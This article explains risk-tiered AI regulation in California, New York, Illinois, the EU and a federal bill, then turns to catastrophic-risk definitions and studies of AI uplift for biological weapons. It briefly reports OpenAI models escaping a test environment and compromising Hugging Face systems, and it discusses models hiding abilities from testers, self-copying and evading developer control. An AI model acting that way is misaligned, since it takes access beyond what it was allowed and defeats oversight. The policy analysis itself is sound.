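# Risk tiers in the regulation of AI models, and the catastrophic risks used to justify them

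## What risk-tiered regulation of AI models is

Under risk-tiered regulation of AI models, a government sorts models, or the companies that build them, into tiers by how much harm they could do, and places heavier legal duties on the higher tiers. Most AI software falls below the lowest tier and carries no duties under these rules. The top tiers cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies produce. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed rules of this kind, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal version.

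Sorting AI models into tiers is meant to concentrate the cost of safety work on the most dangerous ones. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman who backs a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." He wants the duties to fall on the few companies with the most powerful models, and to spare start-ups the paperwork. This works only if those companies' models are also the most dangerous, and much of the dispute over tiers is about whether any dividing line separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

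### The parts of a tiered rule

A tiered rule needs a hazard to guard against and a measurable proxy for that hazard, because nobody can measure a model's danger directly. It also needs a cut-off on the proxy, duties that increase with each tier, and someone to check that companies comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has all of these. The hazard is a catastrophe, roughly an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the cut-off is 10^26. Any developer above that cut-off must publish basic facts about each new model. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A state office receives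 reports of serious incidents.

The weak point of risk-tiered regulation is the proxy it uses for danger. A rule based on the number of operations used to train a model will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Test results track danger more closely, but they depend on the quality of the tests and arrive late. Revenue indicates who can afford compliance and has little to do with danger.

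### How a developer makes and releases a model

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers (called weights or parameters) that a program uses to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

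Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Post-training turns it into a product. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming problems. Much of this uses reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely in future. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Post-training makes the model more capable too, which is a problem for any rule that measures a model only once before assigning it a tier.

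A developer's own staff usually use a model first, and some models are never released outside the company. Outsiders see little of this internal use, but a thief could steal the model's weights during this stage. The model could also do damage within the company if it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools and access to the company's computers.

Developers normally deploy a model through a website, an app or an API, and keep the weights on servers they control. They can then watch for misuse, close accounts, change how the model behaves or switch it off. An open-weight release removes these controls, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copies once they have been downloaded.

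Lawmakers can attach a duty to any of these points. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have required a written safety protocol before training began. New York's law requires a public report by the time a new model is deployed. SB 53 includes models that a company uses only internally. When a duty applies later, the developer knows more about the model but can prevent less of the harm. For a model with open weights, a duty needs to apply before the weights are uploaded to be useful.

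### Two older systems

Risk tiers were used in other dangerous work before they were applied to AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for federal AI rules, borrows from American biosafety levels for laboratories and the US Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities.

A biosafety level is a set of precautions for a laboratory that handles infectious agents such as viruses and bacteria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, a professional association of biosafety specialists.

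| Level | Infectious agents | Example | Typical precautions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well understood, not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Baker's yeast | Hand-washing, gloves, training, decontamination of waste |
| 2 | Cause human disease, moderate risk | *Salmonella* | Limited access; a safety cabinet for any work that might splash or create an aerosol |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease through inhalation | Tuberculosis bacterium | Two self-closing doors, air flowing into the room, live material opened only in a cabinet |
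| 4 | Frequently fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | Airlocks, sealed walls and floors, air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out |

Sorting biological agents into biosafety levels depends largely on judgement about how ill an agent makes people, how it spreads and whether medicine can help. Authorities looking at the same facts can disagree. For example, US guidance places HIV at level 2, while the European Union puts it in a risk group that points to level 3.

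The levels are also advisory. They are set out in CDC's manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, whose editors acknowledge that some people use it as regulation. Separate federal rules bind laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous agents. The manual includes summaries of what scientists know about each major pathogen, which CDC's *Agent Summary Statements* describes as only a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment of the work it plans.

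The World Health Organization (WHO) has moved further from fixed levels. Earlier editions of its guidance sorted biological agents into risk groups and laboratories into levels, and readers assumed that an agent's group determined the laboratory level it required. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2024) calls this a misconception, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. The manual distinguishes a hazard, something that could cause harm, from a risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, but it poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

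The nuclear system depends much more on arithmetic. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) bases a facility's category on how far the consequences of an accident could reach. Category 1, which includes the department's larger reactors, is for facilities where an accident could have significant consequences off the site. Category 2 is for those where it could have significant consequences across the site, and category 3 is for those where significant consequences would be only local. Facilities below category 3 are exempt from the federal safety-analysis requirements.

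For most facilities the measure is the quantity of radioactive material. The department has worked out a threshold for each radioactive substance. For category 3 it is the amount whose release would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem. For category 2 it is the amount that would give 1 rem to someone just under 300 metres away. (An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) Most sites hold a mixture, so the operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results:

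Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

where Q is the quantity on site and T the threshold. A store with 60% of the category 3 threshold for one substance and 50% of the threshold for another scores 1.1, which puts it in category 3 even though neither substance would do so alone.

This first pass is deliberately rough so that a manager can do it quickly. If the result is below category 3, the process stops. Otherwise, the operator may carry out a fuller analysis of the material's form, its location and how easily it could disperse. For example, the category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 is based on a highly volatile form, half of which would escape in an accident. An operator who holds it as a solid may be able to justify a figure of 1%, which raises the threshold fifty-fold. The analysis must assume that preventive and protective controls are absent, so an operator cannot lower a plant's category by installing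 better filters.

Even here, the inputs can be disputed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has had its own version of the calculation, with less cautious assumptions about how the lungs absorb radioactive material. That version can put a facility in a lower category, where the department requires less analysis.

### How far the comparison holds

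The two-step design carries over to AI rather well. A count of operations quickly screens out nearly every developer, and tests of what a model can do provide the fuller analysis for the rest. The practice of not giving credit for controls also carries over. A model that declines to help with a weapon may still contain the knowledge needed, and anyone who gets hold of the weights can try to train the refusal away. It makes sense to assess what a model could do with its safeguards off, and to judge the safeguards separately.

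The comparison fails because the dangers of an AI model are harder to know in advance. A microbiologist can read about Marburg virus before the vial arrives, and a nuclear engineer can look up the dose that a given quantity of plutonium would deliver. A developer starting a training run knows how much computing power it will use but has only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. The developer has to test the finished model to find out, and testers can miss abilities that users later discover.

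According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, laboratories keep a poorly understood agent at level 4 if it is closely related to a level 4 agent, until there are enough data to confirm the level or change it. A regulator could likewise put the successor to a top-tier model in the top tier until tests showed that it belonged elsewhere. But nearly every new frontier model is closely related to the last one, and usually more capable, so this rule would put almost all of them in the top tier. That may well be right for safety, but the tiers would no longer separate most frontier models by risk.

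A biosafety level 4 laboratory is designed to contain pathogens, while AI companies generally build models for the public to use. Containment is therefore a good guide to protecting model weights and supervising internal use, but a poor guide to regulating a model already on sale. Unlike a store of plutonium, a model can also become more dangerous after it is assigned a tier, because better prompting, new tools or further training can push it past that tier.

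The two systems are weaker legal precedents than their reputation suggests. The energy department's categories apply to sites it owns or leases, and the biosafety manual is advisory. Neither is an example of a government imposing tiers on unwilling private companies. Licensing of commercial nuclear power plants would be a closer precedent.

### Tiers by use and tiers by model

The best-known tiers in AI law classify uses of AI. The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and sets demanding rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The same model can power both a high-risk hiring tool and a recipe app. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a higher tier for those that pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Only these rules for models are directly comparable to the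 American laws on frontier models.

Regulating by use makes sense for a biased hiring tool, because the harm comes from the job the tool does. It works badly against someone planning an attack, who will not register that purpose with anyone. In that case, the developer is the only party a regulator can reach in advance. The objection to tiers by model is that a model may be hazardous, but the risk depends on who uses it, where and for what. WHO's complaint about risk groups is similar. Governor Gavin Newsom of California relied on a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

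### From the 2023 order to the state laws

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order directing the government to require reports from companies training models above it. The reports were to cover the companies' safety tests and the security of their model weights. The order set a single tier with a duty to report. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would stay below that level. Nobody could enforce the promise, but company-written frameworks later became the core of the state laws. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

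California considered a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as versions of them that a developer had fine-tuned for more than $10 million. Besides the protocol before training, developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down, an outside audit every year from 2026, and reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill divided AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shares a Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. Critics thought the wording was vague and feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Supporters pointed out that the size thresholds excluded small companies.

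The bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by computational size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could create a false sense of security while smaller models posed similar dangers.

A year later he signed SB 53, also Wiener's, which kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the audit, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care with duties to publish and to report. So despite the veto message's comments on size, the lasting change was to the duties attached to the tier. New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators drop the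 ban and replace a threshold based on computing costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

Illinois then revived part of SB 1047. Its SB 315 passed almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the law's requirement for a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't apply until a year later.

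Levi and colleagues, at the law firm Skadden, see the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the three laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three states anyway. The second reading looks better on which developers are covered, at least for California and New York, whose thresholds match, but the laws do differ in what they require developers to do. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

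The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would keep the 10^26 threshold and add tiers for "large" and "very large" developers based on their spending on AI development, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

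## What the law counts as a catastrophe, and the case for acting before one

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. In both, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

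### The American definition, clause by clause

The words "foreseeable and material" exclude dangers that nobody could have anticipated and dangers too slight to matter. Neither text sets a probability threshold. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is material.

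The FRONTIER Act would add a test of how much risk is acceptable. Licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether the largest developers had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. If that means comparing expected values, the test is lenient. A model worth $20 billion a year to its users, with a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss, has an expected annual loss of $10 million. At the same odds, the model would fail the test only if the loss exceeded $2 trillion. The people who benefit may not be the people at risk, and the bill has no rule for weighing one group against the other.

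Both texts cover a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a developer also has to consider what a thief could do with an unreleased model. The model only has to contribute materially to the harm, even if there are other causes. That suits a weapons plot, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and probably accomplices. But neither text specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material.

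The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The number 50 is arbitrary, and an earlier draft of SB 53 used more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The $1 billion figure covers only property, tangible or intangible. It is unclear whether a cyberattack would count if it closed a region's factories for a week and cost billions in lost output but damaged little property. It is similarly unclear whether losses from falling share prices would count under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act excludes lost equity value. Another Assembly analysis lists the same exemption among the amendments to SB 53, but the enacted definition doesn't contain it.

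The two texts differ most on weapons. California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list and defines the assistance by its availability rather than its quality, covering assistance "that is not publicly available".

The category for unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law makes this comparison with a human because these crimes generally require a guilty mind, which courts do not attribute to software. Evading control can count without a crime, but the casualty or damage threshold still applies. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then sat idle would therefore not have caused a catastrophe, although its developer would have good reason to worry that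 it might.

Both texts exclude information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. But chatbot answers that people post on a website might still qualify for the exclusion, because a website is not a foundation model. The federal bill has a further gap. Its weapons clause does not repeat the words about foundation models, so a developer could argue that help from any free chatbot is "publicly available" and falls outside the clause.

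The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that works out from a photograph why an experiment failed is giving help that can't be found in a library.

### Europe's systemic risk and OpenAI's severe harm

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

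The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, lists four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code must also look for others. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the American definition, because a campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and damage no property.

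The European definition covers more, but its threshold is less clear to developers. The Code partly makes up for this. Developers who sign it choose what level of risk is acceptable, but they must set measurable criteria for it in advance, so that they cannot adjust the criteria when a release date approaches.

A company that operates in both places has to satisfy both definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this by combining the American figures with the four European categories. It has no worked-out tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

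OpenAI's standard is much higher than California's. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people are killed or badly injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed California's threshold roughly tenfold but fall short of OpenAI's. The company says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is defensible for a company deciding where to concentrate its research, but a government also has to worry about attacks that kill 500 people.

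To be tracked most closely under the framework, a danger must also be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of around 2021. Its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria. These definitions may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

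### Two invented cases

Suppose that over a year, criminals use agents built on a frontier model to run 200,000 frauds with an average loss of $6,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. The agents talk to the victims and move the money without supervision, and both American texts expressly mention theft by false pretense. But both also require a single incident, a term neither defines. If one gang ran every fraud from one system, a prosecutor could plausibly call it one incident. If 5,000 unconnected criminals ran 40 frauds each, the average loss would be only $240,000 per incident, even if each criminal's frauds were counted together.

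There is a reason for the distinction, even though the victims lose the same amount either way. Scattered fraud produces complaints from the first week, so the developer can close accounts and improve its monitoring while the losses are still small, which isn't possible in a sudden disaster.

Suppose a gang has a frontier model write malware, but picks the targets and launches the attack itself, destroying $3 billion of equipment at several ports. This falls outside SB 53's definition because malware isn't on California's list of weapons and humans supervised the attack throughout. A lawyer would have to strain the wording to argue that the model evaded its developer's control, since it was the gang that got past the model's refusals. The same damage would count if the gang had typed one instruction and left the model to carry out the attack unsupervised. The FRONTIER Act mostly fixes this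 by adding cyber weapons.

| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic risk | OpenAI's severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 unconnected criminals use agents to steal $1.2 billion | No: many incidents | No: many incidents | Arguable: no fixed sum and no single-incident rule | No: too small |
| A gang directs a model that writes malware, causing $3 billion in damage | No: humans in charge | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | Probably: cyber offence | No: too small |

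### Why act before the harm

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators justified the law by citing concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also found that developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Their reasoning rests on a more general argument for regulating some dangers before anyone has been hurt.

Most industries became safer by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will be enough for AI, because some harms could be irreversible or global and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. They add that a model might conceal dangerous abilities during tests, and that competition could push developers to prioritize speed over safety.

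The irreversibility argument is strong for an engineered pandemic. It is weaker for most cyberattacks, after which victims can restore from backups and repair the flaw. It also does little to justify a threshold of 50 casualties, since a society can survive and learn from an event that injures 51 people. A better reason for the low threshold is that a small disaster may be a warning of a larger one.

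Most of the victims would also be outsiders. Someone who dies in an epidemic never bought the model or agreed to its terms, and had no way to pay the developer to be more careful. The law usually addresses this problem through liability. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

This works only if the developer can pay. Let H be the size of the harm, A the most the company could ever pay, and d how much a precaution reduces the annual probability of the harm. Society should be willing to spend up to d × H a year on the precaution. If A is smaller than H, a company concerned only with its own losses will spend no more than d × A.

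For example, a precaution that halves a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $500 billion disaster (d = 0.0005) is worth $250 million a year to society. To a company that could pay at most $50 billion, it is worth $25 million a year, so the company will skip it if it costs $100 million a year. If victims have only a one-in-five chance of proving their case in court, the precaution's value to the company falls to $5 million. Proof would often be hard, because attackers hide their tracks and a criminal's own choices come between the developer and the victim.

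Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. US law requires nuclear plant operators to carry it but also caps what the industry has to pay, so the public would still bear the largest losses.

The liability argument fits poorly with tiers based on size. The biggest developers could pay for a $1 billion loss, so liability gives them a reasonable incentive to prevent one. The incentive is weakest for a small company with a dangerous model, the kind of company that revenue thresholds spare. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

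### Counting only the risk a model adds

Some critics of these laws argue that regulators should count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. They say that if a terrorist could find the same recipe in a library, restricting the model burdens its users without protecting anyone. Lawmakers already accepted much of this argument when they wrote the exclusion for public information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written before 2025, judged that models at the time did not raise catastrophic risk above the level that existed without AI.

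The principle is sound, but its effect depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of a major attack is 1% without AI, and ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.2 percentage points. A rule that lets each model add up to 0.25 points to the risk already present would permit all ten, and the chance of an attack would triple to 3%. If the added risk were instead measured from the original 1%, the second release would already exceed the limit.

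OpenAI measures biological and chemical weapons risk against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But its Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

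A baseline fixed in 2021 also becomes unrealistic, because once anyone can download an open-weight model with a given ability, refusing the same help elsewhere prevents much less harm. A sensible compromise would be to count open-weight releases in the baseline, since nobody can recall them, but not models on a rival's servers, which the rival can still fix.

The objection is now much weaker for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Unlike anything available in 2021, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

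### Existing law and thin evidence

One argument against a special law for AI is that it would add little but paperwork, because murder, fraud, hacking and the possession of biological weapons are already crimes, and victims can already sue a careless company for negligence. This is fairly persuasive for the 5,000 fraudsters, whom prosecutors can charge under ordinary statutes, but much less so for the worst cases. The threat of prison does not deter an attacker who expects to die or to stay hidden, and if an AI agent acted on its own, there may be nobody with criminal intent to charge.

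Negligence law has a different problem, because victims must show what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and practice varies across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding, and the scores measure written commitments rather than conduct. Even so, a company that adopted the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by borrowing from the others' frameworks.

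A separate complaint is that nobody knows how likely these disasters are. A legislature can estimate next year's road deaths from last year's, but it has no comparable record of AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technological change. It also finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often do not align with established risk management.

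Thin evidence is a good reason to be wary of a ban, which would do needless harm if the danger turns out to be small. It is a much weaker reason to oppose duties to test and report, since these produce the missing evidence. SB 53 could produce more of it. Its definition of a critical safety incident counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report under that heading an escape that hurts nobody. The FRONTIER Act would drop this condition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a near miss in which the company's models got out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

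### Spending on resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that managing AI risk should become centred on society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence today. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think it unwise to rely only on making models behave well or on limiting who has them. They also argue that how fast AI transforms society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly models improve.

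Resilience has an advantage over rules for developers. Faster repair of software flaws, or larger stocks of medicine, would help whether an attacker used an American frontier model, a foreign open-weight model or no AI. A law for developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations does nothing about the last two cases.

The point about slow organisations gives less support to relying on resilience alone. Attackers face practical obstacles too, such as a lack of laboratory skill, but defenders often need a hospital board or a regulator to approve a new way of working, and attackers don't. If a hospital takes a year to replace vulnerable software, its defences will lag behind the attackers' tools, and any delay a developer can impose on attackers becomes more valuable.

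Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept some of this. They agree that slowing change can gain valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They also favour a broad range of defences. They therefore disagree with supporters of tiered rules mostly about priorities, and a government could follow their advice on resilience while keeping SB 53.

OpenAI asks governments for both security requirements for developers and more investment in cyber defence, during what it calls a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders a possibly temporary advantage. The company has an interest in the second request because it sells AI that defenders would use, but the two policies fit together. Biology is the area where resilience is least able to replace rules for developers, because even a fast vaccine programme takes months to protect most of a population, while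 a company can restore its computers from a backup within days.

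## Biological weapons

Biological weapons come first on most lists of catastrophic AI risks because a small group could, in principle, start an epidemic that kills millions. Unlike a bomb, a contagious pathogen keeps causing harm as it spreads. Defences also lag behind outbreaks. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

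The difficulty of making biological weapons has so far been a large part of the protection against them. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to make them in the early 1990s and had no known success, although it later killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The fear is that an AI model could give people like the cult's members some of that scientist's expertise. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had.

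### From intent to harm

An attacker has to plan the attack, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, all without attracting attention. A chatbot could help most with planning, which is largely reading and reasoning, and with production, where it could suggest why an attempt failed. It can help much less with obtaining materials, which depends on suppliers and money, or with poor manual skill.

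A biological attack fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are 50% for planning, 20% for materials, 5% for production and 20% for release. The overall chance is then 0.1%. A model that raised planning to 75% and production to 10% would triple it to 0.3%, even if materials were no easier to get. Modest help at two stages can therefore matter, but a strong barrier at any other stage would still keep the overall chance low.

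### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known test of practical laboratory knowledge, asks about problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question requires picking every correct statement from a list. In the original results, reported in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. OpenAI's newest flagship has since scored about 61%, counting only the questions it answered, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a research group that works on biological threats. The group found that the model showed no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, and scores fell on two of SecureBio's other tests.

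A high score means that a model can diagnose a problem an expert has described well. A novice might not notice the problem, or might describe it badly, and would still have to carry out the remedy.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to real use by testing people working with models. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with several frontier models and some with only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. (The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.) On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the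 experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

The models often did better alone than when a novice directed them, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities. About 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Models gave no advantage on one test, where every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the advantage. If so, much of the benefit on other tests may have come from finding and sorting published material, which is a problem for laws that exclude publicly accessible information. The study is also limited because only ten people answered the written questions, some participants had experience testing language models, and nobody did laboratory work.

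The largest laboratory trial produced different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The companies' safety filters were turned off.

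Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

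This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hardly anyone finished, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied a stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether participants could obtain materials and set up a laboratory themselves, which might have been harder still.

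Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next, which would put most of the difficulty with the user. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows what to do with one's hands. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes more of the difficulty to the models. The team, from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Before doing any bench work, participants had to make choices that they could settle at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

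The 29 were probably more careful or capable than the rest, so better advice would not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift. For now, the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are well over a year old.

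### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

In May 2025, before either study had reported, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its own safety policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect its weights from theft. The company had tested the model through trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and virology and biology tests. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out, based on these tests, the level of uplift that the protections were meant for.

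That is a weaker finding than showing that the model was dangerous. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's policy lets it "deploy a model under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". The company also wanted practice with the protections before it depended on them. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for models that could help a novice create a known threat, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so.

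The laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4, doesn't show that these precautions were unnecessary. Its results came after the precautions, and they don't rule out a doubling of success. An unneeded filter is also likely to do much less harm than a missing one, because a company can loosen a filter that obstructs some legitimate biologists but can't take back dangerous help it has already given.

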